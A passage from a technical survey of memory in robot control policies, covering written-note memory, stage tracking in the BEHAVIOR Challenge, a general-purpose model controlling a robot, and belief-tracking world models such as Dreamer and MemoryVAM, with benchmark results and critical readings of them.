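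In the real scooping task, video memory and written notes also made up for each other's weaknesses. With notes alone, the robot often went for the next scoop before recording the last pour, so it undercounted. With images alone, it waited for the pour but ran out of stored frames. With both, it succeeded in 93% of trials.

*HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the fairest comparison between the formats. It tests two systems with the same high-level model, the same labelled events and the same π0 arm policy. One stored an image of each event, and the other, HeLM, wrote a note. On five real tasks, such as pressing a button a set number of times and wiping each part of a window once, HeLM completed 85.7% of the subtasks and the image version 72.9%. When a trial counted only if every step came in the right order and the robot stopped at the end, HeLM succeeded in 81.3% of trials and the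 image version in 29.3%. The image version often failed to stop, since several pictures of the same button don't contain a total. All five tasks depend on facts that are easy to put into words, so they favour text.

HeLM's text memory also stayed small. After eight events, HeLM used less than 6 GB of graphics memory, while the image version used 28 GB. HeLM was slower than the image version at first because writing the text takes time, but it was about 2.5 times faster on long tasks. It pressed a button the right number of times in every trial for counts up to seven.

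Notes also make training data easier to collect. When the notes hold all the history that the high-level model uses, each training example needs only one image and one piece of text. Kim and colleagues could therefore generate about 130,000 examples by pairing images from short recordings of single subtasks with many different notes, without recording every long task from start to finish.

### When the notes are wrong

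Each new version of the written notes depends on the previous one, so a false entry can mislead every later decision. About 64% of HeLM's failures came from errors in detecting events, mostly from registering something that had not occurred, such as a drawer opening, and the system could not correct the notes afterwards. Another 31% were failures of the arm. The model reasoned well from its notes, since only 5% of failures were steps in the wrong order and the robot never failed to stop.

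Even a very accurate detector can corrupt the notes because it runs so often. If it checks 200 times in an episode and reports a false event once in 1,000 checks, it corrupts the notes in 18% of episodes. HeLM lowers the risk by first checking only whether an event has occurred, and rewriting the notes only if one has. A version that did both in one step made more premature entries and completed 67.7% of the subtasks, compared with 85.7% for HeLM. The detector can also miss an event that begins and ends within an action chunk, because it runs only between chunks.

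Readable notes can help people see why a robot fails, even when its scores are modest. Xu and colleagues added notes to π0.5 and tested it on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a radio, presses its button and puts it back. The average share of completed stages rose from 30% to 40%. In the logs, the model without notes went straight from picking up the radio to putting it down. With notes, it chose the button press at the right time but completed it in only 10% of trials. A reader of the logs can therefore tell that the failure now comes from controlling the arm, which more memory won't fix.

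On a simulated parcel-sorting task, the average rose from 41.7% to 63.9%. Three-quarters of that gain came from the first two stages, following the parcel and picking it up, which each rose from 50% to 100%. The rest came from placing the parcel in the barcode-scanning area, which rose from 50% to 83.3%. The model without notes sometimes skipped this step. On a real arm that only had to put a block on a plate, which requires little memory, the rise from 62.5% to 66.3% came from a single extra success in 20 trials.

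Xu and colleagues compared their system with plain π0.5, so some of the gain could come from adding a second model that chooses subtasks. Kim and colleagues tested that possibility on the LIBERO-Mem benchmark, with 20 rollouts for each of ten tasks. π0.5 alone succeeded in 36.5% of rollouts. Adding a high-level model without notes lowered success to 12.0%, because the model repeatedly failed to keep track of which steps were finished and sent the arm the wrong commands. With notes, success rose to 58.5%.

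HeLM and UniMem both rely on a list of events that someone defines for each task, so it is unclear how a robot would know what to write down in an unfamiliar task. MEM needs no such list, but it learns from subtask labels and large amounts of data. If a job's stages are known in advance, the notes can be just the number of the current stage.

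## The BEHAVIOR Challenge: tracking the stage of a household task

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a robotics contest in which a simulated robot does household jobs that take several minutes. The 2025 winners reduced the robot's memory to a single number, the current stage of the task. The 2026 runner-up used the same idea, while other researchers had a general-purpose AI model control the robot.

### The contest

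The robot has a wheeled base, a torso that bends, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking hot dogs, with 200 demonstrations of each. The tasks take 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest takes about 14. The robot had twice the average human time to finish. Each team ran every task ten times, with the objects in different places. The organisers then ran the five best entries on ten hidden set-ups per task.

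The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot has met at the end. A robot that puts three of the required four toys in a box would score 0.75. The final score is the average over all attempts and tasks.

### A radio on the way up and on the way down

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which the team built on π0.5. In the radio task, the robot lifts a radio, turns it on and puts it back. The gripper holding the radio looks almost the same near the start and near the end, so a policy without memory may put the radio down too early or lift it again. In the popcorn task, opening the microwave looks much like pressing its button after loading the popcorn.

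Their remedy has four steps:

1. They cut each demonstration into equal slices of time, between 5 and 15 depending on the task, and label every frame with the number of its slice. These slices are the stages.
2. A classifier, which is a single layer on top of π0.5's vision-language model, learns to guess the stage from the current camera images and the identity of the task.
3. While the robot works, the system holds one stage number, and a vote over the last three guesses decides whether that number changes.
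4. The policy receives the stage number as an extra input when it generates the next action chunk.

The classifier does not receive the stage number that the system holds, because it could learn to copy that number during training. It predicts the stage from only the images and the task, so identical views get the same prediction whatever happened before. The classifier alone therefore can't resolve aliasing. The system's memory is the stage number, which it carries from one vote to the next.

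### How the vote works

The vote can move the stage number by only one step at a time:

- It goes up by one if at least two of the last three guesses name the next stage.
- It also goes up by one if all three name the stage after that, which suggests that the robot is ahead of the count.
- It goes down by one if all three name the previous stage, so that the robot can repeat a step that failed.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

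After any change, the system discards the stored guesses and starts collecting new ones. The table applies the rule to eight made-up guesses, starting in stage 2. It assumes the system always waits for three guesses before voting, as in the version He, Ye and colleagues used for their own entry a year later (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026).

| New guess | Stored guesses | Stage after the vote | Reason |
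|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Too few guesses |
| 9 | 2, 9 | 2 | Too few guesses |
| 9 | 2, 9, 9 | 2 | Stage 9 is too far away to count |
| 3 | 9, 9, 3 | 2 | Only one guess for stage 3 |
| 3 | 9, 3, 3 | 3 | Two guesses for the next stage |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Too few guesses after the change |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 3 | Too few guesses |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | Three guesses for the previous stage |

The second and third guesses resemble those in a radio rollout that Larchenko and colleagues show. The classifier sometimes guessed stage 9 while the robot was first grasping the radio, but the stage number stayed at 2. If the stage number had already been 8, two guesses of 9 would have moved it forward, so the same images have different effects at the start and end of the task.

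The robot usually carries out each chunk in 20 steps at 30 steps per second, so a new guess arrives about every two-thirds of a second and the vote over three guesses covers only about two seconds. The stage number, however, can stay the same for minutes. It works like a very small recurrent state, with at most 15 values, or less than 4 bits.

### Neighbouring stages that look alike

Larchenko and colleagues' method suits tasks like the radio one, where similar-looking views are several stages apart. It would not work for the plate that needs three wipes. Suppose the three wipes are stages 0, 1 and 2, and withdrawing the arm is stage 3. The second and third wipes look the same, so the classifier predicts the same stage for both.

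If that guess is always 1, the stage number never gets past 1 and the robot keeps wiping. If it is always 2, three guesses move the number from 0 to 1 and three more move it to 2. That takes about four seconds, halfway through an eight-second wipe, so the robot withdraws its arm after the second wipe instead of the third.

A detector for the end of each wipe, like the subtask end classifier in Mem-0, avoids this problem because it doesn't have to identify which wipe has ended.

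### What the 2025 score shows

The winning entry scored 0.260 on the hidden set-ups and completed 12.4% of the tasks in full. The runner-up, a team from NVIDIA, scored 0.251. Larchenko and colleagues did not isolate what stage tracking contributed, because they had a small budget and prioritized winning over ablations.

The classifier's accuracy is not good evidence either. It predicted the right stage about 99% of the time on the training data, but its predictions in rollouts were noisy enough to need the vote.

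Larchenko and colleagues measured the effect of one rule that depends on the stage number. If the gripper closed completely in a stage where it never did so in the demonstrations, the system treated this as a missed grasp and reopened the gripper. On 13 tasks with three attempts each, the rule raised the Q-score by a factor of 2.2. Stage tracking may therefore have helped by making missed grasps easier to detect, which has little to do with aliasing.

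The radio task also needed its own rule, which moved the system back two stages if it reached the last stage with the task unfinished. The task could be unfinished because the stage number had advanced too early or because the robot had failed to turn the radio on.

In a sample of 15 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues attributed about a third of failures to clumsy grasping and releasing. Doing steps in the wrong order, which stage tracking should prevent, was also a common failure. The recordings were part of the cause, because some demonstrators had kept moving after the task was done, and the policy learned to stop early.

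### The runner-up in 2026

The 2026 contest doubled the tasks to 100 and used seven simulated scenes instead of three. It also cut the time limit to 1.5 times the average human time. The organisers ran the best entries on 20 hidden set-ups per task. According to the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), each rollout stays connected to the same policy server from start to finish, so a policy can keep a history.

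He and colleagues came second with a world-action model, which, like EM-WAM, predicts future video as well as actions. Their policy has two kinds of memory. It receives images from one and two seconds earlier along with the current ones, and a separate progress estimator supplies the stage number, which the policy uses in the same way as the 2025 entry.

One part of the estimator predicts the stage from three moments spread over the same two seconds, and a vote like the one in the table filters its predictions. The only notable change to the rule is that the stage number can't go back once it reaches the last stage, so an early jump to that stage is permanent.

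The other part receives 32 seconds of joint positions and eight seconds of images from the head camera. It predicts which subtask the robot is doing, such as opening a particular door. The system uses this prediction to switch between adapters, small sets of extra weights that He and colleagues trained for picking, placing, opening and closing.

The 2026 entry by He and colleagues scored 0.615 on the hidden set-ups and completed 41.2% of tasks in full. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 on a different set of tasks, but 50 tasks appeared in both contests. On the public set-ups of those 50, the 2026 entry averaged 0.588 and the 2025 winner 0.261, even though the 2026 robot had less time.

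### Stage estimates against a clock

The table shows how the score rose as He and colleagues added parts to their system. The figures come from public set-ups of all 100 tasks.

| Version | Q-score | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 0.434 | 21.3% |
| Adapters for groups of tasks, stage number from a clock | 0.480 | 25.2% |
| Adapters for groups of tasks, stage number from the estimator | 0.494 | 26.9% |
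| Adapters for skills added, best set-up chosen for each task | 0.581 | 38.1% |
| Final system, average of three runs | 0.613 | 40.9% |

The second and third rows come closest to testing stage tracking. In the second, the stage number rises with elapsed time, whatever the robot has done. He and colleagues take the estimator's advantage as evidence that accurate stage numbers matter. But the difference is only 0.014, and three runs of their final system on the same tasks scored 0.605, 0.617 and 0.619, so a gap that size between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

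The clock is also a poor guide to the stage. It reaches the last stage only near the time limit, which is 1.5 times the average human time. In a task with 15 stages, numbered 0 to 14, a robot working at human speed finishes when the clock is only at stage 10. The clock still did nearly as well, which suggests that most tasks don't depend much on the exact stage. It could also mean that a rough sense of early and late is enough, since that would distinguish the start of the radio task from its end.

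He and colleagues did not test a version without any stage number, so they did not isolate what stage tracking contributed either. Their policy also had two earlier sets of images in every row, which may have resolved some of the same ambiguities. They did check that the policy responds to the stage number by giving it wrong ones for 2,000 recorded moments of one task, assembling gift baskets. The errors in its predicted actions changed by different amounts in different stages, and most in the last one.

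For 24 tasks in which each subtask usually falls within one time slice, He and colleagues also took the stage number from the predicted subtask. The Q-score rose from 0.681 to 0.707, and full completions rose from 52.5% to 56.3%, an increase of nine out of 240. The gain is too small to be certain.

Grouping the tasks made a clearer difference. Seventeen of the 100 tasks begin in the same kitchen with a similar view, so He and colleagues divided all 100 into 17 groups, with no two tasks in a group starting in the same room. Using a separate adapter for each group raised the score from 0.434 to 0.494. The kitchen tasks look alike, but their instructions differ, so the adapters addressed confusion between tasks rather than hidden state.

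### Stages that follow the work

The 2025 winners entered again in 2026 and came ninth. With 20,000 demonstrations that people had annotated with the skill in use, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, could check their old stages against the actual steps. The match was poor:

- On average, only half the frames in a stage belonged to its most common step.
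- The borders between stages were no closer to the real borders than random ones would have been.
- Demonstrations of the same task differ in length by about 20%, so in a task with 11 stages, the slices could be wrong by about two stages.

They replaced the 1,093 time slices with 413 stages based on the annotated skills. An algorithm kept similar-looking states of the same appliance in separate stages, which addresses aliasing. It also merged consecutive repeated steps into one stage, so the new stage number doesn't indicate how many repetitions the robot has completed. The vote now covers 120 simulation steps, or four seconds, and each stage must last at least two-thirds of its shortest duration in the demonstrations.

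On the 50 tasks from 2025, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Larchenko and colleagues did not test the new stages separately, and they had also trained the model for longer on twice as many tasks. In a review of ten tasks, failures due to the wrong order of steps fell from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes (episodes with several causes are split among them). Better stages may explain some of this drop, but they had also trimmed the ends of recordings where the demonstrators kept moving after finishing.

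In a task that involves packing books, the robot still sometimes tried to pick up the books before it had put the box in position. Larchenko and colleagues verified that the stage number was correct at the time, so the policy received the correct stage number but did not follow it.

### The winner and the fourth-placed team

The North Star, a Huawei team that came fourth in 2025, won the 2026 contest with a score of 0.683 and fully completed 48.2% of the tasks. The official leaderboard, which He and colleagues reproduce, describes the team's method only as a hierarchical form of physical recursive self-improvement, a label for systems that improve using their own results. This doesn't explain how the team dealt with views that look alike.

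*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the system that came fourth, which combines a policy that has a short window of recent images with a longer record of what the robot has done. The record stores the commands the robot carried out and the images before and after them, and it keeps unexecuted proposals separate. When something goes wrong, a vision-language model uses the record to determine how the next attempt should differ.

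Adding this correction system raised the score on the public set-ups from 0.604 to 0.641. On the hidden set-ups, the contest entry under the same name scored 0.498. The public score may be higher because it came from a later version, or because some choices happened to suit the public set-ups.

A test on a real robot gives better evidence that a record of failures helps. The robot made pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes, and had to recover after mishandling the filter. With a small added network that used the history of the failure, the policy recovered in 94 of 100 trials at one step and 82 of 100 at another. Without the network, the same policy simply tried again and recovered in 14 and 8 trials. The network also had its own training, so the gain does not come from memory alone.

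### A general-purpose model at the controls

In autumn 2026, several groups let large AI models control the robot directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks, including the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, without any training on robot control. Before the test, Astra used demonstrations of each task to write a package of notes and code. For BEHAVIOR, the notes mostly covered grasping particular objects, using two hands or a tool, checking results, and recovering from mistakes. The researchers then froze the package, and every attempt began in a new session.

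Astra fully completed 37% of the tasks within the official step limit. It attempted each task only once, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 points. The result is close to the 41.2% that He and colleagues reached with a trained policy.

He and colleagues put the average for preparation and a single attempt at over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task. Most of these tokens are repeated input, which is cheap to process. At the researchers' estimate of about $1 per million tokens, that comes to roughly $70 per task.

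Within an attempt, Astra keeps the full history of its observations and actions, which it can use to tell apart states that look the same. But the researchers list tracking progress over many subtasks as a remaining weakness, and BEHAVIOR was one of the two benchmarks with the lowest success rates.

Larchenko and colleagues also used Astra in their 2026 entry, for 14 tasks on which their trained policy did badly. Astra first practised in the simulator, where it could save the scene, retry a single step and check which goal conditions it had met, and then wrote down what worked. Each contest attempt started from a frozen copy of the practice session, but Astra no longer had these tools.

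On the 14 tasks, Astra scored 0.639 and the trained policy scored 0.108. The choice of tasks exaggerates the gap, because Larchenko and colleagues picked tasks on which the policy was weak and Astra had mostly done better in trials. Only 106 of Astra's 140 attempts were ready by the deadline, and the whole submission scored 0.446, compared with 0.392 for the trained policy alone.

Astra's attempts took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated time, and cost tens of dollars each. The trained policy cost about 30 cents per attempt, or $300 for a full evaluation of 1,000 attempts. The simulation also paused while Astra was thinking, which would not happen in a real kitchen.

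Practice in the simulator has worked for other agents too. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents that explored each task for 128 episodes and wrote their own control programs averaged 46.5% on six 2025 tasks that had been hard for earlier entries.

Larchenko and colleagues first tried a cheaper arrangement in which the trained policy stayed in control while a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitored it for trouble and called Astra for short recoveries. The monitor's video window was initially 10 seconds, which was too short to show that the robot kept failing the same grasp, so they extended it to 30 seconds. They still could not attribute any gain to the recoveries.

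When Astra controlled the robot throughout, most of its failures came from imprecise movement, especially in pouring and placing. It also sometimes looped when a task looked complete but was not. A full record of the past doesn't help if none of its images shows which condition is still unmet.

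## World models that track a belief about hidden state

The stage number in the BEHAVIOR Challenge entries is a single best guess, with no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A belief state provides that estimate by assigning a probability to every possible state. Some world models (learned models that predict what happens when a robot acts) keep an approximate belief state while the robot works.

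### A cup in one of three drawers

Suppose a cup is in one of three closed drawers and nothing in view shows which. The robot can open a drawer and look inside, but if the cup is there, the robot fails to see it 10% of the time, perhaps because a cloth hides it. The robot starts by assigning each drawer a probability of 1/3.

It updates this belief in two steps, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats as the classical problem of state estimation. Prediction uses the transition probabilities T to account for what the last action may have changed. Correction uses the observation probabilities O to account for what the robot then sees:

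p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) · bₜ(s)

bₜ₊₁(s′) = O(oₜ₊₁ | s′) · p(s′) / Σₓ O(oₜ₊₁ | x) · p(x)

The sum in the second line runs over all states x and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Opening a drawer doesn't move the cup, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. If the robot looks in the left drawer and sees no cup, the correction step multiplies that drawer's probability of 1/3 by 0.1, the chance of missing a cup that is there. It multiplies the other two probabilities by 1, because the robot is certain to see no cup on the left if the cup is somewhere else. The products add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives the second row of the table.

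| Looks so far | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Left, no cup | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Left and middle, no cup | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| All three, no cup | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After three failed looks, the belief returns to its starting value, so the robot should search again. Prediction would matter if something could change between looks. If there were a 10% chance that a person had moved the cup to one of the other drawers, the left drawer's probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.09 before the robot looked again.

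Once the robot closes the left drawer, the camera shows the original scene again. A reactive policy that always takes the same action from the same view keeps opening the left drawer, so it finds the cup only if the cup is there. A policy that picks a drawer at random needs 3.3 looks on average, while one that always opens the drawer most likely to hold the cup needs 2.3.

### Why exact updates fail on images

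The update needs an initial distribution, a transition model and an observation model, as *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) points out. A person can write down all three for the drawer example in a minute, but nobody can do so for a robot with a camera. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and the observation model O would have to give the probability of every such image in every state. The states are just as numerous, since they include the position of each object, and the update sums over all of them.

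Engineers have long approximated the belief. A Kalman filter represents it as a Gaussian, a best estimate with a spread around it, and a particle filter represents it as a finite set of sample states. A Gaussian over the cup's position has only one peak, so it poorly describes "left or right, but probably not the middle". Particles can describe that, but a particle filter still needs the two models.

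Choosing the best action from a correct belief is also hard. For tasks of fixed length, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For tasks without a time limit, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists several approximate solvers, but they need the transition and observation models or a simulator of them.

### The recurrent state-space model

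A recurrent state-space model learns everything it needs from recorded images and actions. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it as part of a system called PlaNet. The model's state has two parts, a memory vector h and a short random code z, and three networks update them at every step:

- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prediction, before the next image arrives: ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
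- Correction, after it arrives: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

The sign ~ means that the value is sampled from a distribution the network outputs. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the image and predict the reward.

Suppose the robot in the drawer example has found nothing on the left and is about to open the middle drawer. The memory h should contain the failed look, so the prediction should assign a 43% probability (0.48 × 0.9) to codes for a cup in view, compared with 30% if the robot had not looked anywhere. When the image arrives, the correction replaces the prediction with a code for what the image shows, and the next memory update uses that code.

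Training minimises two quantities at every step, apart from the reward term:

−log p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

The first is the image reconstruction error, which pushes the state to contain what the image shows. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction was from the correction.

Hafner and colleagues compared the full model with one version that had no random code and another that had no deterministic memory. The memory helped the model retain information over many steps, but the random code mattered more, because the agent did not learn at all without it. They suggest that partial observability might explain this. If a camera can't show the full starting state, what follows looks random to the agent, and a purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures. They also suggest that the noise may make the plans more cautious.

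### From PlaNet to Dreamer

PlaNet uses its model to choose each action over ten rounds of planning. In each round, it draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, predicts their rewards without generating images, and uses the best 100 to narrow its search. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan and repeats the process.

Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks with camera images as the only input. In one, a cart has to swing up a pole and can leave the camera's view, so the system has to keep track of it while it is out of sight. PlaNet scored 821 on this task after 1,000 episodes, close to the 862 that D4PG, a leading method without a world model, reached after 100,000. Over the six tasks, PlaNet needed about 200 times fewer episodes, though its final score was lower than D4PG's on five of them.

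The next system, Dreamer, replaces the search at every step with a learned policy. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained this policy on sequences predicted by the world model. They also trained a second network to estimate the reward beyond the end of each sequence. Dreamer achieved an average score of 823 on 20 simulated tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet.

DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian code with a set of discrete choices, according to *MuDreamer* (2024). The change was meant to improve performance on Atari games, but discrete choices also suit a belief like the one about the drawers, because they can give high probability to two separate possibilities and none to anything between them.

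In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used one configuration of DreamerV3 for more than 150 tasks. DreamerV3 was the first system to learn to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. Episodes last up to 30 minutes, but this is weak evidence of long memory because the player's inventory already records most of the progress, which leaves the agent less to remember.

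### Dreamer on physical robots

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained DreamerV2 directly on four robots, with no simulator and no demonstrations. In one hour, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. When the researchers started pushing it, it adapted within ten minutes.

Two robot arms used a world model to learn to move objects between bins from camera images, with a reward only for grasping or dropping an object. After 8 hours one arm moved 2.5 objects per minute, and after 10 hours the other moved 3.1, close to the speed of a person steering the arm. Methods without a world model learned only to pick up an object and drop it back into the same bin.

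The fourth robot is a small cylinder on wheels that has to drive to a fixed spot. The right motor command depends on which way the robot is facing. It looks the same from both sides, so one image from above doesn't show its heading, which makes this a real case of aliasing. Dreamer inferred the heading from earlier images and learned the task within two hours.

DrQ-v2, which has no world model and normally uses only three stacked frames, did about as well. The robot's heading becomes visible as soon as it moves, so a very short window is enough. The experiments on the four robots show that learning from predicted sequences saves a lot of practice time, but none of the robots had to remember anything for long.

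### Predicting video from one frame

World-action models predict future video as well as actions, and they are much larger than Dreamer. They are usually built on a network pretrained to generate video, including video of objects falling, sliding and stacking. In one common design, the video network takes a few recent frames and the instruction and begins to generate the next frames. A second network, the action decoder, takes the internal features of that prediction and outputs an action chunk. The runner-up in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge used a model of this kind.

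Predicting the future does not by itself resolve aliasing, because the prediction needs the same missing history as the action. For example, the plate that needs three wipes looks the same after each one. A video model that matches the demonstrations perfectly but receives only the current frame will generate another wipe two times out of three and a withdrawal one time out of three. Every video looks realistic, but none of them depends on how many times the robot has already wiped.

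A robot that follows these videos makes exactly three wipes 15% of the time, no more often than the best memoryless policy. Following such videos can't outperform the best memoryless policy on any task, because each video is generated from only the current frame and random noise. The video therefore contains no more information about the past than the frame does, and a policy that acts on it is still reactive.

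*Kairos* (2026), the report on a world-action model of the same name, measures this kind of loss as regret, which is the lowest cost a planner can expect using the model's compressed state minus the lowest it can expect using the full history. If the cost is 1 for a wrongly wiped plate and 0 for a correct one, a state that keeps only the current frame has a regret of 0.85.

The Kairos paper argues that a model should keep what matters for control, such as the position of a cup, its contact with the gripper and the progress of the task, but can discard the texture of the table. The evidence is indirect because it comes from benchmarks of generated video and predicted actions. The paper leaves to future work any test of whether the model reduces regret on real robots.

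### MemoryVAM

In *Memory VAM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two existing video-based policies a record of the episode. Their method, MemoryVAM, uses an image encoder trained to match pictures with text to turn each past frame into one vector. A small network then condenses up to 600 of these vectors into 16 or 32 memory tokens. The tokens go directly to the action decoder and also to the video network, so that the predicted future can depend on the past. An added classifier uses the tokens to judge when the task is complete and stop the robot.

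The memory learns mainly from the error in the predicted video. Two smaller objectives train it to reconstruct how each frame differed from the one before and to recognise the last frames of a demonstration. Nobody has to label the stages of the task.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Mem, the benchmark with identical-looking bowls and plates, running 20 rollouts for each of ten tasks. The two policies are VPP and Cosmos-RF, which use different video networks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over groups of tasks.

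| Version | Place an object once (2 tasks) | Repeat a set number of times (4) | Order and position (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP, no memory | 20.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| VPP, memory to action decoder only | 27.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| VPP, memory to video network only | 62.5 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| VPP, memory to both | 75.0 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Cosmos-RF, no memory | 2.5 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
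| Cosmos-RF, memory to both | 70.0 | 42.5 | 23.8 | 40.5 |

Adding memory only to the action decoder hardly helped. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the video network, which still predicts the future without using the past and so gives the decoder features that conflict with its memory. The result supports the argument that the prediction itself should use the history.

Counting many repetitions and rearranging objects remained difficult. VPP with memory lifted a bowl three times in 90% of rollouts, five times in 35% and seven times in none. Cosmos-RF lifted it seven times in 35% of rollouts, but swapped two bowls correctly in only 10%.

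The base models were also weak. Kim and colleagues measured 36.5% for plain π0.5 on the same benchmark, although their training and scoring may have differed. The gain from 5% to 42.5% is therefore little evidence of how much MemoryVAM would add to a stronger policy.

On a real robot, MemoryVAM based on Cosmos-RF averaged 78% over five settings, and the same policy without memory averaged 1%.

| Real-robot setting | No memory | MemoryVAM |
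|---|---|---|
| Pick up a toy once | 0 | 95 |
| Pick it up three times | 0 | 100 |
| Pick it up five times | 0 | 40 |
| Move an object, then return it to its place | 0 | 80 |
| Find a toy under a cup after the cups may have swapped | 5 | 75 |

Forgetting can't explain all of this gap. Picking up a toy once requires little memory, yet the version without memory never succeeded at it, and its 5% on the cup task is lower than random guessing should give. It may have failed to stop after finishing, or handled the objects badly. The scene gives no clue to the right cup or count, so MemoryVAM's 75% on the cup task and 100% on three pickups still show that it can combine memory with control.

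Unlike a belief tracker, MemoryVAM rereads its stored frames at every step instead of updating a state, so its memory and computation grow with the length of the episode. Jiang and colleagues suggest using a recurrent state for very long tasks.

### What training by prediction rewards

A world model learns to store a fact only if the fact improves its predictions. In the drawer task, the result of an earlier look improves them because it changes what the robot is likely to see in the next drawer.

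In the plate task, by contrast, Dreamer's model can predict the images accurately without counting wipes, because it receives the robot's action as an input. Given the action "wipe", the next images show a wipe, and given "withdraw", they show the arm withdrawing, whatever the count. The model needs the count only if it has to predict a reward for exactly three wipes. A world-action model has to predict the video without being told the action, so the count does improve its prediction, but only at the end of each wipe, as in ordinary imitation learning. CAMP avoids this limitation by training its recurrent state to reconstruct the arm's past movements at every step.

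DreamerV3 further weakens the reward for remembering small facts. It switches off the penalty for a wrong prediction whenever the divergence is below 1 nat (a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits), so that training concentrates on reconstruction once the predictions are good. An even guess between "cup" and "no cup" adds only 0.69 nats. If everything else in the image were predictable, the model could guess evenly for every drawer without penalty, and training would not push it to record which ones the robot had searched. Real images usually contain enough other surprises to push the total above the threshold, so this is a limit on what training guarantees, not a measured failure.

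### Whether small details survive

A model can't remember a detail that it never encoded. Reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, and a 4-by-4-pixel button covers only 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image, so the model can reproduce the table almost perfectly and still leave out the button.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested this by shrinking the important objects in five simulated tasks, for example a target to a third of its size and a ball to a twelfth. Their model keeps DreamerV3's recurrent model but, instead of reconstructing images, trains the state to match a compressed code of the current image and penalises redundant information in the state. It did much better than DreamerV3 on the shrunken objects and about as well on standard tasks.

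*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) also matched Dreamer without reconstruction, on the survival game Crafter. These agents still need some visual objective. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 depends mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards, and Morihira and colleagues' agents did badly when trained without reconstruction or a replacement for it.

Details can also change while the model predicts ahead. In one sequence that Wu and colleagues decoded from the robot arm's model, a motionless orange ball turned green. That would be harmless if the robot only had to move any ball to the other bin, but it would ruin a task that required remembering the colour.

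### Whether the model represents uncertainty

The recurrent state-space model represents uncertainty explicitly only in p(zₜ | hₜ), its distribution over the next code. An exact Bayesian update carries every possibility forward to the next step, but this model draws one sample from the corrected distribution and passes only that sample to its memory. It can still behave correctly if the memory holds the evidence, such as "left drawer searched, nothing found", and the network turns that evidence into sensible probabilities when needed.

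Whether the predicted probabilities match how often events happen remains an open question for most of these systems. Rewards and success rates, the main results for PlaNet, Dreamer and DayDreamer, don't measure whether an event given a probability of 48% happens 48% of the time. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its predictions, which prevents complete certainty, but the purpose is to keep training stable.

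*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the same problem in recurrent policies generally, which have no designated place for uncertainty. It proposes keeping two vectors, one for the best estimate of the hidden state and one for how uncertain that estimate is, and giving both to the policy.

A video model represents uncertainty only through differences among the videos it generates. After the robot fails to find the cup in the left drawer, each video would show the cup in one particular drawer. The robot would have to generate many videos to find that the middle and right drawers are equally likely, which takes far more time than a control loop usually allows.

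### How long the state lasts

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), recurrent world models keep coherent beliefs over thousands of steps in the game NetHack, far longer than policies with a few stacked frames do. Results are more mixed on Memory Maze, a test built specifically for memory. An agent explores a random 3D maze and then has to return to particular objects again and again, so an agent with good memory needs to explore only once.

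*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) found that passing Dreamer's memory from each training batch to the next improved its results. The original Dreamer started every batch with an empty memory, so it had little chance to learn to remember anything for longer than a batch. The agents tested still did well only in small mazes and fell short of people in large ones.

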